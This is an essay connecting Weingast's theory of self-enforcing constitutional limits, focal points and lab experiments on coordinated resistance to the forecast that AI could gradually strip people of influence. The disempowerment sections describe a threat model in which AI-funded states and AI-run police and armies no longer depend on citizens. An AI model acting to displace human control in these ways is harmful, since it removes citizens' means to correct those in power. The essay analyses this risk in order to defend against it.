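# Bright Lines and Citizen Coordination Against Gradual AI-Driven Loss of Human Influence

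## How citizens hold rulers to limits, and how AI could reduce human influence gradually

Most constitutions limit what a government may do, but no higher police force can make it comply. One explanation for why some governments comply anyway is that their citizens would act together against them if they did not. Barry Weingast, a political scientist at Stanford University, formalized this explanation in 1997. It relies heavily on bright lines, which are limits so clear that people who disagree on much else would agree whether a ruler has crossed them.

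In January 2025 a group of AI researchers described a danger they called gradual disempowerment, which seems to lack a bright line. In their account, AI systems replace people step by step in the economy, culture and government, and people lose influence over all three although nobody seizes power. Weingast's explanation covers rulers who commit recognisable violations, and it is unclear whether it also applies to a slow loss with no obvious culprit.

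### Why a ruler would respect a limit

Every ruler needs the support of some people to stay in power, whether they are voters, taxpayers, officials or soldiers. Weingast (1997) argued in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* that officials respect citizens' rights when it is in their own interest, which is the case when they would lose support they need by violating those rights. Political scientists call such a limit self-enforcing.

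*The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* (Weingast, 2005) starts with the smallest version of the problem, in which two citizens must police a sovereign who controls the government. He needs the support of at least one of them to stay in power. Suppose he commits a transgression, meaning that he breaks a limit that protects a citizen, perhaps by seizing her land. She can acquiesce or challenge him, which takes effort and puts her in danger. If she challenges him alone, she fails and ends up worse off than if she had only lost the land. If both citizens challenge him, he loses power. Each citizen therefore has good reason to resist only when she expects the other to resist, and a sovereign who expects both to resist will leave the land alone.

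But the two may disagree about what the sovereign owes them. A landowner and a merchant would probably draw the limits of government in different places, and Weingast stressed that citizens have trouble settling such differences on their own. In a later essay, which Econlib excerpts, he observed that a government can exploit disagreement about rights by violating the rights of some citizens "while retaining the political support of others". It may even share the proceeds with those supporters, a tactic known as divide and conquer.

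Weingast's main historical case is England's Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament deposed James II and then adopted a Bill of Rights that specified what the crown could and could not do. According to PolicyEd's *Why Do Some Democracies Survive While Others Fail?* (2022), an educational film from the Hoover Institution, the Bill of Rights enabled citizens to "recognize, agree, and act" when the crown overstepped, and later kings concluded that they had to follow the rules to stay on the throne.

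The Econlib excerpt gives an American example that fits the argument more closely. In 1798 the governing Federalists passed the Alien and Sedition Acts, which let them jail opposition newspaper editors. Federalist voters, whose support the government needed, stood to gain from silencing the opposition. But enough of them judged the Acts illegitimate and switched sides to vote President John Adams out in 1800.

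Both cases are successes, and anyone explaining success can always find examples. Most attempts at constitutional government do not succeed. Sonia Mittal and Weingast, whose work PolicyEd's *Credible Commitments* summarises, cite a finding that the median democracy lasts only sixteen years. They argue that durable constitutions are unusual because the people with the power to disrupt democracy choose not to use it.

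### Coordination, focal points and common knowledge

The two citizens are in what game theorists call a coordination game, where each person's best choice depends on what they expect the others to do. Traffic lights solve an everyday coordination problem. As the American Institute for Economic Research (AIER) points out, the choice of green for go and red for stop is arbitrary. A driver can safely cross on green because she expects drivers on the other road to stop on red. AIER uses the example to distinguish two functions of a constitution, which constrains government by forbidding some actions and also coordinates the public and the parts of government with one another. In Weingast's account, the constraint depends on the coordination, because a prohibition holds only as long as citizens expect one another to resist violations.

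People can sometimes coordinate without a law or other instructions by each choosing the option they expect the others to choose. Such an option is called a focal point, a term the economist Thomas Schelling introduced in his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*. Schelling told the Richmond Fed (2005) that he had designed an exercise to find out whether people could coordinate without any communication. He asked people where they would go to meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate beforehand. According to the American Economic Association, many of his students chose the clock at Grand Central Station at noon.

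They could, but they chose Grand Central for a local reason. Schelling was teaching at Yale in the 1950s, when most male and female students in New England attended separate colleges. Couples met in New York, and their trains all ended at Grand Central. Schelling told the Richmond Fed that when he put the question to later students, they almost never named the station. Paris still has the Eiffel Tower, but other cities have no meeting place as obvious. Focal points come from shared experience and can fade when that experience does, so a constitutional limit that one generation fought for may not be a focal point for the next.

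Coordination also depends on what people know about each other's knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* gives the example of students who each arrive for class knowing that the instructor will be late, but who may each think that nobody else knows. If one of them announces it to the class, the students learn nothing new about the instructor, but the fact becomes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on without end. This step can matter a good deal in politics. A citizen who privately believes that the government has cheated cannot tell from that belief whether her neighbours would join her in the street, but a televised court ruling or a full public square gives her some idea.

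A bright line makes all of this easier. Parents who tell a teenager not to stay out too late will argue about whether midnight was too late. If the rule was "home by eleven", a strict parent and a lenient one will agree that midnight broke it, even if they disagree about the punishment. *Missing Discussions* (2024), a study of why medieval Islamic political thought produced so little theory about institutional checks on rulers, gives an example from government. Religious law might fix a tax of 10 percent on particular goods while leaving open what the ruler could properly spend the money on. Any trader charged 12 percent can tell that the ruler broke the limit, but people can disagree about whether he spent the revenue properly. A ruler who wants to overreach will therefore do better to misuse the revenue than to raise the tax.

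Hadfield and Weingast (2014) generalised the point in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*. When ordinary people enforce rules by withdrawing cooperation or damaging an offender's reputation, they need a shared scheme that settles what deserves punishment. Work on self-enforcing constitutions tends to put the same requirement first. *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* surveys that work, and the first condition it lists is that a constitution publicly establish sufficiently clear limits on the ruler's authority. Publicity matters as much as clarity, because an exact figure in an annex that nobody has read gives citizens no reason to expect one another to enforce it.

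### How people could lose influence without a seizure of power

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that large institutions serve human interests partly because people deliberately control them by voting, going on strike, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. The larger reason, it argues, is that economies, cultures and states have always needed people to function. This second influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

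The economy depends on people as workers and consumers, and people depend on it for wages and goods. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US gross domestic product, and payments for labour have stayed near 60 percent of it for over a century. Someone can buy coffee because farmers, hauliers and baristas work for wages, and because she earns a wage herself. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people moved into more complex ones. Kulveit and colleagues expect that AI could eventually compete with people across nearly all cognitive work, so that workers would by default no longer receive most of the money. Firms that kept humans in charge of decisions would lose business to firms that did not. Workers who foresaw this would have less reason to train for jobs that might disappear, which would speed up their replacement.

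The argument about culture has the same structure but is more speculative. Ideas and customs have needed people to pass them on, and a belief that badly damaged the community holding it tended to disappear with that community. This roughly limited how harmful a culture could become. If AI systems increasingly write, select and pass on what people read and watch, ideas could spread without benefiting any human community, and harmful ones could spread faster than people learn to resist them.

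Gradual disempowerment comes closest to Weingast's subject when it affects governments. States have needed citizens as taxpayers, workers, soldiers and officials, and Kulveit and colleagues, following the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, attribute much of the growth of responsive government to that need. David Duvenaud, a co-author, said more bluntly in an interview with Robert Wiblin that democracy came from competition between nations, which pushed them to educate and empower their people, rather than from moral enlightenment. Kulveit and colleagues' main example of how the need for citizens might end is a state funded by taxes on AI profits instead of taxes on its citizens' labour. Such a state could neglect schools without shrinking its budget, and it would risk less revenue by ignoring voters. If AI also ran its police and army, it would no longer depend on soldiers who might refuse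 an order to fire on a crowd.

The nearest existing parallel to an AI-funded state is the rentier state, which earns most of its income from a resource such as oil. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state with its own income can buy the loyalty of the groups it needs and leave everyone else with little say. Their account is better than the one in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which draws the comparison with Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman and states that most citizens of such countries live in abject poverty. That claim is doubtful for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments share a good deal of oil money with their citizens. Citizens of an AI-funded state might likewise live comfortably and still be powerless.

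The token-tax proposal aims to tax AI early, before governments lose the incentive to look after people. Kulveit and colleagues also favour taxing AI revenue, partly to redistribute it, but they warn that a government that hands out AI-generated wealth gains economic leverage over the people who live on it. Redistribution would therefore make up for lost wages but also make people more dependent on the state.

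This is one of several ways losses in one domain could speed losses in the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more workers. If voters ask the state to protect culture from AI-made content, the state gains more control over what voters see and believe. Kulveit and colleagues do not assume that any human or AI plans this. Firms, ministries and individuals each adopt AI because it helps them, and those that hold back lose out to those that adopt it.

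Human influence could start to decline well before AI systems work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that people will first compete against teams of humans and AI. If these teams outcompete people working unaided but produce work that departs from what their human members value, economically important work could drift away from human values.

The whole argument is a forecast, and it has critics. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that states would lose their reason to put citizens first, but predicts that power would collect in the hands of a few people, whom everyone else could at least identify and blame.

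### What citizens would have to recognise

Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it, and answer "not necessarily". In a simplified model they present, wages rise early in automation and collapse only later, before automation is complete. They also describe a milder outcome, relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer and elections continue, but people's share of economic and political decisions shrinks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that the loss of influence becomes permanent only when people have also lost every realistic means of restoring it, and that measuring the loss involves a value judgment about which kinds of influence matter. Citizens who disagree on that judgment will disagree about whether anything has gone wrong, and in Weingast's model this kind of disagreement protects the sovereign.

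A gradual loss of human influence is unlikely to include an obvious moment of alarm. An insurer might automate its claims department, or a ministry might let an AI system draft its regulations. Each step would probably be legal, and many customers and voters would welcome it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario set around 2049 in which governments rush relief to visibly collapsing industries but neglect the slower loss of people's economic role.

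Weingast's account and the forecast of gradual disempowerment raise the question of whether a slow, scattered loss of influence ever produces an event that enough people would recognise as a violation, and expect others to recognise, for them to act together. If it does not, people might still agree on a bright line in advance, so that crossing it would be such an event.

Putting this to use involves judging whether a particular event, such as a mass layoff or the handover of a government power to an AI system, can serve as a trigger for joint action. It also involves drawing lines where none exist, for instance by naming decisions that a human official must always make, and making them widely known before anyone reaches them. Kulveit and colleagues list the thresholds beyond which human influence becomes critically compromised among the open research questions, so nobody can yet place a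 line exactly at the point of danger. A line can work without that precision, just as a speed limit can work without marking the exact speed at which a road becomes unsafe, but it must come early enough that citizens can still penalize whoever crosses it.

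## Set up the game: who gains, who loses and what resistance costs

*Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) reports an experiment in which people played Weingast's game for money. Cason and Mui invented numbers for what the ruler gains, what his victims lose and what resistance costs, which make it possible to calculate exactly when resistance is worthwhile. Anyone judging a proposed bright line can substitute their own rough estimates.

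### The payoffs

The game has a leader and two groups of citizens, A and B. The leader moves first and can respect the limits, transgress against one group or transgress against both. Both groups see his move, and each then challenges or acquiesces without knowing what the other will do.

If the leader respects the limits and nobody challenges him, he gets 6 and each group gets 8. The victim of a successful transgression loses 6, of which the leader gains 3 and the rest is wasted. When he targets one group, he passes 1 of the 3 to the other group, the beneficiary, and keeps 2. A group that challenges him loses 1 whether or not the challenge works, and it works only if both groups take part. If it works, the leader ends up with nothing and each group has 7, which is 8 minus the 1 it lost by challenging.

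The payoffs below are for the leader, group A and group B, in that order.

| Leader's choice | Both acquiesce | Only A challenges | Only B challenges | Both challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transgression | 6, 8, 8 | 6, 7, 8 | 6, 8, 7 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Against A, with a share for B | 8, 2, 9 | 8, 1, 9 | 8, 2, 8 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Against B, with a share for A | 8, 9, 2 | 8, 8, 2 | 8, 9, 1 | 0, 7, 7 |
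| Against both | 12, 2, 2 | 12, 1, 2 | 12, 2, 1 | 0, 7, 7 |

The combined payoff to the leader and citizens is 22 when he respects the limits, 19 when he gets away with targeting one group and 16 when he gets away with targeting both. A joint challenge reduces the total to 14, because the leader loses his 6 and the groups together lose 2. Resistance is therefore most useful when the threat of it is enough to make the leader respect the limits.

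### Why a single round favours the leader

Suppose the players meet only once and each cares only about their own payoff. The leader's choice depends on how the groups would respond to each of his options, so we work out their responses first.

After a transgression against both groups, a group that acquiesces gets 2. A group that challenges gets 7 if the other joins in and 1 if it doesn't. Each group wants to do whatever it expects the other to do, so "both challenge" and "both acquiesce" are both stable. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Challenging could gain a group 5 and risks losing 1, so a group should challenge if it thinks the chance of the other joining is better than one in six.

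A transgression against A alone, however, leaves B with 9. Challenging would give B 8 if A acquiesces and 7 if A challenges, so B does better to acquiesce whatever A does. A can work this out, and challenging alone would only reduce A's payoff from 2 to 1, so A acquiesces too. The same holds with the roles reversed.

The leader can therefore count on 8 if he picks one victim, compared with 6 if he respects the limits. Transgressing against both groups would bring him 12 if they acquiesce and nothing if they challenge. The game has three equilibria, meaning combinations of choices where no player could do better by changing only their own. In these, the leader transgresses against both groups, only A, or only B, and neither group resists. "No transgression" is not an equilibrium, because the leader can always move from 6 to 8 by choosing a victim and paying off the other group.

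A leader who is unsure how the groups will respond can estimate the chance of a joint challenge. If he considers only the current round, he does better to respect the limits than to attack both groups when his estimate is above one half. For divide and conquer, the break-even chance is one quarter because he has less to gain. A fairly modest risk of joint resistance would therefore deter him from dividing the groups, but even that risk is hard to create because of the payment to the beneficiary.

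### What changes when the game repeats

Rulers and citizens usually deal with each other for years, and a group that benefits from one transgression may be the victim of a later one. Weingast used this repeated interaction to show how citizens could restrain a leader who divides them. Under his trigger strategy, each group challenges every transgression, including those that benefit it, as long as the other group has always done the same. Once a group lets a transgression pass, the other stops defending it, and the leader takes from both in every later period.

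The beneficiary is the player most tempted to break this arrangement. Suppose the leader has targeted A, and B expects A to challenge. If B also challenges, it gets 7 now and 8 in every later period. If B acquiesces, it gets 9 now and 2 in every later period. By acquiescing, B gets 2 more now (the share of 1 plus the saved cost of 1) but 6 less in every later period.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how much B cares about the future. Economists measure this with a discount factor, written δ, which is the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next period. A δ of 0.9 means that B values 1 next period as much as 0.9 now. The factor can also include the chance that the game ends before the next period. B's two options are then worth:

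- challenge: 7 + 8δ + 8δ² + … = 7 + 8δ/(1 − δ)
- acquiesce: 9 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 9 + 2δ/(1 − δ)

Challenging is at least as good when 6δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/4.

A victim doesn't need patience to join a challenge, because joining gives it 7 today instead of 2. The leader expects every transgression to leave him with 0 instead of 6, so he respects the limits and the groups never have to act. If they once failed to challenge a transgression, the threatened punishment would be believable, because the leader attacking both groups while neither resists is already an equilibrium of the single round.

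A threshold of one quarter is easy to meet. Someone who values a payoff a year away at 90 percent of its value today would meet it even if the leader moved only once every thirteen years. But the threshold depends on the payoffs. B needs a discount factor of at least (s + c)/(s + c + L), where s is the beneficiary's share, c is the cost of challenging and L is the loss in each later period.

If resistance were more dangerous and cost 4 instead of 1, the threshold discount factor would rise from 0.25 to about 0.45. Larger bribes also raise the threshold, but the leader can only share what he has taken. If he gave B all 3, the threshold would be 0.4 and he would gain nothing. If the transgression wasted nothing, he would have up to 6 to hand out, and the threshold could reach 0.54. A smaller future loss also makes acquiescing more attractive. If B expected to lose 2 per period instead of 6,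 the threshold would be 0.5, which matters when a leader splits a transgression into small steps.

### Other outcomes are just as stable

The condition on δ shows that restraint can last once everyone expects it, but it does not rule out worse outcomes. Suppose the leader targets A in every period, whatever has happened before, and the groups acquiesce unless he attacks both. Cason and Mui point out that this is also an equilibrium. A gains nothing by resisting alone, and B prefers 9 to 8. One country could therefore have a law-abiding government while another, with the same payoffs and equally patient citizens, has a government that victimizes the same group indefinitely.

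Something outside the model has to make citizens expect each other to follow the trigger strategy. In Weingast's account, a constitution can do this by serving as a focal point. For the strategy to work, B must treat a transgression against A as the same offence as one against B, even though B profits when A is the victim. This is easier if the limit forbids an act regardless of who the victim is. Under the strategy, a single failure to resist permanently ends the protection of both groups. Real societies sometimes recover from such failures, so their citizens are probably following a less strict strategy.

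In Weingast's version, the leader exploits any past failure to resist. Cason and Mui added the possibility that the leader could also punish a beneficiary for having challenged him. They also assumed that some people dislike a leader's profiting from transgressions enough to give up some of their own payoff to stop him.

Suppose B would benefit from the leader's transgression against A but sincerely wants it to fail. B joins A in challenging the leader, who then makes B the victim in the next period. If A also cares about stopping him, A joins B's challenge, and the leader gives up after two defeats. If A cares only about its own payoff, A takes its share of the gains and B remains the victim from then on. B cannot tell in advance which kind of person A is, and so may let the first transgression pass for fear of becoming the next victim.

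### England in 1688

Weingast's own case is the Glorious Revolution. The economic historian Koyama (2026), in *Political and Institutional Development in England*, has since examined how individual members of Parliament behaved during it. England's politicians had split into two parties around 1680, when the Whigs tried to exclude the future James II, a Catholic, from the throne and the Tories defended his right to it. The Whigs lost, and a widespread purge followed, which made them the victims in the game and the Tories the beneficiaries. James became king in 1685 with a Tory-leaning Parliament. That summer he easily crushed a rebellion that had drawn thousands of ordinary people but lacked coordination among the elite.

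James then turned on the Tories, who had been his beneficiaries. In 1687 he suspended the laws penalising Catholics and Protestant dissenters, and Tories saw this as an attack on the Church of England. He gave Catholics military and civil offices that the law barred them from holding, and he ejected the fellows of Magdalen College, Oxford, whose posts contemporaries regarded as a form of property. By November 1688 he had expanded the army from about 9,000 men under his predecessor to more than 30,000. He was still trying to divide and conquer, hoping to replace the Tories with a new coalition of Catholics and radical dissenters, but he had given Whigs and Tories a reason to resist him at the same time.

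Koyama's data cover 228 men who sat both in the parliaments that debated James's exclusion and in the Parliament of 1685. Of the 66 Tories among them, 22 actively supported the Revolution, 18 opposed it and 26 left no recorded position. Of the 36 Whigs, 15 supported it and one opposed it. The Tories had been the king's beneficiaries, and even after he turned on them, those with a recorded position were close to evenly split. Weingast's model treats each group as a single player, but the Revolution succeeded in 1688 with only part of a group defecting.

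The timing fits the repeated game fairly well. Until June 1688 Protestants could hope that James's policies would end when he died, because his heir was his Protestant daughter Mary. Then his wife gave birth to a son, which raised the prospect of a Catholic dynasty. In the game's terms, Protestants now expected the losses from acquiescing to continue for many more periods. Later that month seven leading peers, Whigs and Tories among them, invited Mary's husband, William of Orange, to invade.

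The Glorious Revolution is weak evidence for bright lines. Parliament adopted the Bill of Rights only after James had fled, so the document cannot have brought Whigs and Tories together. They united because James threatened them both, and Koyama argues that the threat was above all religious. William also landed with a Dutch army, which made resistance far less risky than it would have been for the English alone. The case supports the model's prediction that a leader who attacks his own supporters invites a joint challenge, but it gives little reason to think that a written limit would have moved the Tories to resist earlier, when the Whigs were the only victims.

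A written limit might still help preserve an alliance that a crisis has created, which is how Weingast understands the Bill of Rights. Koyama gives more credit to a durable coalition of elites with fairly settled views on religion, foreign policy and the powers of the crown. The later Act of Settlement permanently excluded Catholics from the throne, so Anglicans would not have to choose between their king and their church again. In Koyama's account, the limits lasted partly because the settlement removed the dispute most likely to break up the coalition behind them.

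### What makes a constitution last

Weingast's later work also gives more weight to the stakes of politics. *Self-Enforcing Constitutions* (Mittal and Weingast, 2013) develops a theory of why some constitutions survive and applies it to the first century of the United States. *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution* (Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast, 2015) argues that a lasting constitution must lower the stakes of politics for both ordinary citizens and powerful elites, create focal points that help citizens coordinate against transgressions by officials, and be able to adapt over time.

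Focal points lead people to expect the trigger strategy, which the payoff table alone does not do. The condition about stakes addresses a danger that the game leaves out, since a group in the game can only respond to what the leader has already done. As Law & Liberty's *The Stability of Constitutions* explains, people who believe that a government threatens their assets will often support unconstitutional action to stop it before it acts. If a constitution puts the things they fear for beyond the government's reach, they can accept losing an election. Adaptation matters because real payoffs change over time, unlike those in the table. A bargain that suited every powerful group when they made it may stop suiting one of them a generation later.

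Mittal and Weingast conclude that American constitutional democracy was self-enforcing by about 1800, except on the issue of slavery. For decades politicians had kept the number of free and slave states roughly equal, so that each side could block the other in the Senate. Weingast calls this the balance rule in his *American Civil War Project*. After the rule failed, slaveholders saw Abraham Lincoln's election in 1860 as a direct threat to their economy, and eleven of the fifteen slaveholding states seceded. In *Constitutional Stability and the Role of Countermajoritarian Rules*, Rodriguez and Weingast (2025) return to rules that constrain majorities. Critics have long called such rules anti-democratic.

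The American case also shows that a limit can hold because every group able to disrupt the system accepts it, while harming people who lack that power. The Takings Clause restricts the federal government's power to take private property. Jacobi and her co-authors argue that its text was meant to lower the stakes for property owners, including slaveholders, and to give citizens a focal point for resisting invasions of their property. Mittal and Weingast find that self-enforcing democracy returned after the Compromise of 1877, but only for white men. Someone drawing a bright line should therefore check which groups would have to defend it and whether it protects anyone else.

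### How people play the game

Laboratory experiments can change one condition at a time while holding payoffs constant, which is not possible with historical cases. *Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game* (Cason and Mui, 2007) studied the single-round version, with two responders playing the citizen groups. When the responders could not communicate, leaders refrained from transgressing only 7 percent of the time. When they could send each other non-binding messages about whether they intended to resist, this rose to between 25 and 37 percent, depending on whether they sent them before or after the leader's decision.

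If everyone cared only about money, the messages should have made no difference, because a beneficiary who promised to resist would gain by breaking the promise. Some subjects were apparently willing to pay to stop the leader. But when leaders could read the messages, they used them to choose their victims.

Cason and Mui (2012) had 378 students at Purdue University in the United States and Monash University in Australia play the game repeatedly. Each student was either a leader or a responder for the whole session, and the neutrally worded instructions did not mention rulers or resistance. Some groups of three stayed together for 50 periods and others for eight. In a third version, the experimenter rolled an eight-sided die after each period and broke up the groups when it came up 8. This gave a 7/8 chance of continuing, far above the 1/4 that the trigger strategy requires.

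The table gives average percentages after the first 20 periods. It includes sessions from the 2007 experiment in which groups changed every period. Joint resistance is the share of divide-and-conquer transgressions that both responders challenged.

| How long groups stayed together | Leader transgressed, no messages | Leader transgressed, with messages | Joint resistance, no messages | Joint resistance, with messages |
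|---|---|---|---|---|
| One period | 92.5 | 75.3 | 7.1 | 14.8 |
| Eight periods | 79.8 | 60.1 | 8.4 | 16.0 |
| Until the die came up 8 | 87.9 | 53.2 | 9.5 | 26.9 |
| 50 periods | 67.4 | 44.3 | 14.0 | 22.4 |

Repetition alone deterred leaders much less than it could in theory. Without messages, leaders in every version chose divide and conquer at least half the time. In the die-roll version, they transgressed about as often as leaders whose groups changed every period, and the difference was not statistically significant. Few groups settled on the trigger strategy, though it was available to them.

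Most leaders who divided the responders chose sensibly. With these payoffs, a leader earns less in the current round from divide and conquer than from not transgressing once the chance of a joint challenge exceeds 25 percent. Without messages, the average rate of joint challenges stayed well below that. These averages probably understate how often resistance works, because leaders who met successful resistance tended to stop transgressing and so dropped out of the count. Results also varied widely between sessions with the same rules. Among groups that stayed together for 50 periods and could send messages, the transgression rate was 10 percent in one session and 94 percent in another. A game with many equilibria could well produce such a spread.

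Joint resistance defeated 69 percent of attacks on both responders, above the 50 percent at which such an attack stops being profitable. Leaders quickly learned to avoid these attacks. Nearly half came in the first ten periods, and after that more than 95 percent of transgressions targeted a single responder. Responders could coordinate when both were attacked, but they mostly failed to when one of them was being paid.

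The leaders also retaliated, as Cason and Mui had predicted. In nine of the eight-period games that settled into persistent transgression, only the beneficiary had resisted the leader's opening move. The leader made that person the next victim in eight of the nine. These games exaggerate how hopeless resistance was, because they include only cases where it failed. Of the 30 eight-period games that ended without transgression after the leader had tried divide and conquer, 26 had included resistance by a beneficiary. Resisting was therefore risky for a beneficiary, but it was how most of the groups that escaped transgression did so.

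To test whether fear of retaliation kept beneficiaries from resisting, Cason and Mui ran another version of the eight-period game in which they shuffled the responders' labels every period, so the leader couldn't tell which of the two had resisted him. Beneficiaries resisted 30.2 percent of the time, up from 12.8 percent, and joint resistance rose from 8.4 to 24.8 percent, almost exactly the leader's break-even point. For anyone organising a response to a crossed line, this suggests protecting people who have little to gain from resisting, for instance by letting them commit to it anonymously.

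Private messages helped for a similar reason. When both responders signalled that they would resist, they then resisted together in 48 to 70 percent of cases, depending on the version. When only the victim signalled resistance, they did so in less than 4 percent. A statement from the beneficiaries is much more informative about whether a challenge will succeed, because victims can be expected to object and their objections therefore indicate little.

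In politics the players are usually groups, which might behave differently from individuals, so Cason and Mui (2015) had groups make every decision in *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game*. Groups resisted and used divide and conquer at the same rates as individuals, and communication again helped.

Even a credible threat may fail to restrain the people it targets. Chatziathanasiou, Hippel and Kurschilgen (2020) tested this in *Do Rights to Resistance Discipline the Elites?* with a different game, also with 378 subjects. They gave each member of a six-person group a random rank and paired the members off in every period. If both members of a pair respected the ranking, the higher-ranked one received 10 and the other 1. If they failed to coordinate, both got nothing. In some groups, high-ranked players could share their earnings. In some groups, a period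 in which all three pairs failed to coordinate triggered an overthrow, after which everyone drew a new rank.

High-ranked players could have used transfers to keep the others content, but the threat of overthrow did not make them more generous. When both transfers and overthrows were possible, only 7 percent of groups avoided an overthrow. Some groups became stable later because an overthrow had happened to put generous people at the top. Overthrows helped by changing who was in charge, whereas Weingast's argument depends on leaders anticipating the threat and adjusting. That would be easier for his leader, who alone decides whether to transgress, than for the high-ranked players, who had to rely on one another's generosity to keep the peace.

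None of these percentages would carry over to a real country. The subjects were mostly students playing for modest sums, and a failed challenge cost them a little money, while someone who fails in a real challenge might lose her job or her freedom. The subjects also lacked much of what helps citizens in practice. Cason and Mui's responders could exchange at most a one-word signal of intent, and they had no parties, unions, courts or shared history to draw on. The comparisons between treatments are more reliable than the percentages themselves, because the treatments differed mainly in the condition under study. They give good reason to believe that payments to beneficiaries weaken resistance and that private communication strengthens it.

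The experiments were unrealistically easy in one respect, because Cason and Mui's subjects never had to argue about whether a transgression had taken place. They knew who the leader was, saw exactly what he had done and could look up how much each of them had lost. Many still failed to resist together. A bright line could at best give real citizens the same certainty about what had happened, and those who benefited from a transgression would still be tempted to let it pass. No experiment in this series varied how clear the transgression was, so we cannot tell from the results how much resistance a clearer limit would add.

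## Check whether people would recognise the violation in time

Unlike Cason and Mui's subjects, citizens have to work out what a leader has done from news reports, court rulings and party statements, and they often reach different answers. This is especially hard in democratic backsliding, where an elected government removes constraints on itself, usually in steps. Milan Svolik (2017), in *When Polarization Trumps Civic Virtue*, called backsliding the most common form of democratic breakdown since the end of the Cold War.

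Citizens may excuse violations by their own side. Even if they don't, each step may be too small to be worth resisting.

### Agreement on the rule, disagreement about the breach

Weingast's account requires citizens to agree both that a principle is worth defending and that someone has violated it. Carey, Helmke and colleagues (2019), the political scientists behind the survey project Bright Line Watch, tested both conditions in *Searching for Bright Lines in the Trump Presidency*. They drew up 27 statements of democratic principle, including one that the government does not interfere with journalists. In 2017 and 2018, they asked representative samples of 2,000 to 3,000 Americans how important each principle was to democracy and how well the United States was living up to it.

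Supporters and opponents of President Trump largely agreed on which principles were important but disagreed on whether the country was upholding them. The gap between the two groups on importance was under 10 percentage points for 22 of the 27 principles. For example, 84 percent of opponents and 81 percent of supporters rated constitutional limits on the executive as important or essential, but the groups were 37 points apart on whether the country was respecting those limits. They were also more than 30 points apart on whether people had equal voting rights and on whether electoral districts favoured one party.

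The groups agreed most about corruption, differing by only 6 points on whether officials used public office for private gain and by 12 on whether officials faced sanctions for misconduct. Carey and colleagues infer that a politician risks more by enriching himself than by undermining the courts. That may be too optimistic about corruption as a bright line, because they were looking for principles that most people thought the country was failing to meet, and groups have less room to differ when most people give low ratings. People who agree that officials profit from their posts may also have different officials in mind.

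Experts also differed considerably from the public. Among political scientists, 97 percent rated freedom of the press important or essential, compared with 73 percent of the public. For protection from political violence, the figures were 92 and 68 percent. So a line that seems obvious to specialists may have far fewer defenders than they expect.

People's views of a limit also change with who holds office. Carey and colleagues cite Pew Research Center polls in which 82 percent of Republicans said in 2016, under a Democratic president, that giving presidents more power was too risky. A year later, under Trump, 65 percent of Republicans said so, while the share of Democrats rose from 66 to 87 percent. Republicans' trust in the integrity of elections also rebounded after Trump won in 2024, according to Dartmouth's *Bright Line Watch Stands Sentry on Democracy* (2025).

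### Why voters excuse their own side

Voters can value democracy sincerely and still support a politician who damages it. Graham and Svolik (2020) formalised this in *Democracy in America?*, building on Svolik's earlier model. Suppose the only policy issue is a scale from 0 to 10. A voter at position *x* who considers a candidate at position *y* gets a payoff of

−α(x − y)² − δM

where α is how much she cares about the policy, δ is how much she cares about democracy, and M is 1 if the candidate has taken an undemocratic position and 0 if not. Every voter dislikes undemocratic conduct, but each also dislikes policies far from her own.

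With α = 1, δ = 8 and candidates at 4 and 8, everyone above 6 votes for the candidate at 8 if both behave democratically. If that candidate then proposes something undemocratic, voters between 6 and 7 switch to the other candidate, while those above 7 stay because the alternative is too far from what they want. If the candidates are instead at 2 and 10, the right-hand candidate loses only the voters between 6 and 6.5 by making the same proposal. Fewer voters switch, even though they value democracy as much as before, because defending it now means accepting a candidate further from what they want. Polarization among voters has a similar effect because it leaves fewer people near the middle who might switch.

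In Weingast's game, the leader shares his gains with the beneficiary in return for her acquiescence. With a partisan voter, the leader can get the same acquiescence by giving her a policy she already wanted, so he keeps all of his gains.

Graham and Svolik tested the model on 1,691 Americans in August and September 2018. Each respondent made 16 choices between two imaginary candidates for a state legislature, whose party, policies and personal details varied at random. In some contests, one candidate took an undemocratic position, such as saying that a governor from his own party should ignore unfavourable rulings by judges the other party had appointed. The descriptions avoided loaded words such as "gerrymandering", so respondents had to judge for themselves whether a position was undemocratic.

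An undemocratic position reduced a candidate's share of the vote from 50.0 to 38.3 percent on average. But random assignment produces many unusual contests, such as one between two Democrats with nearly identical policies. In contests with combinations of party and policy typical of real elections, the penalty was only 3.5 percent. When the candidates came from different parties, 63.1 percent of respondents backed their own party's candidate if both behaved democratically. That fell to 54.8 percent if their own candidate behaved undemocratically, a loss of about 13 percent of his party's supporters. Strong partisans were less than half as likely to punish their own side's candidate as people who leaned towards the other party.

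Penalties of this size could decide a close race but would hardly matter in a district that one party wins by 20 points. Respondents also punished candidates more severely for underpaying taxes or having an affair than for violating democratic principles.

Hypothetical choices have no consequences, so Graham and Svolik also examined a real one. The day before a 2017 special election for Montana's seat in the US House of Representatives, one of the two main candidates assaulted a journalist. Many people had already voted by post, but those who voted on election day could take the assault into account. Graham and Svolik compared how the two groups shifted in each precinct and found that voters punished him by crossing party lines only in politically moderate precincts. The assault made no detectable difference in strongly partisan precincts, even though it was about as clear a violation as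 voters ever see.

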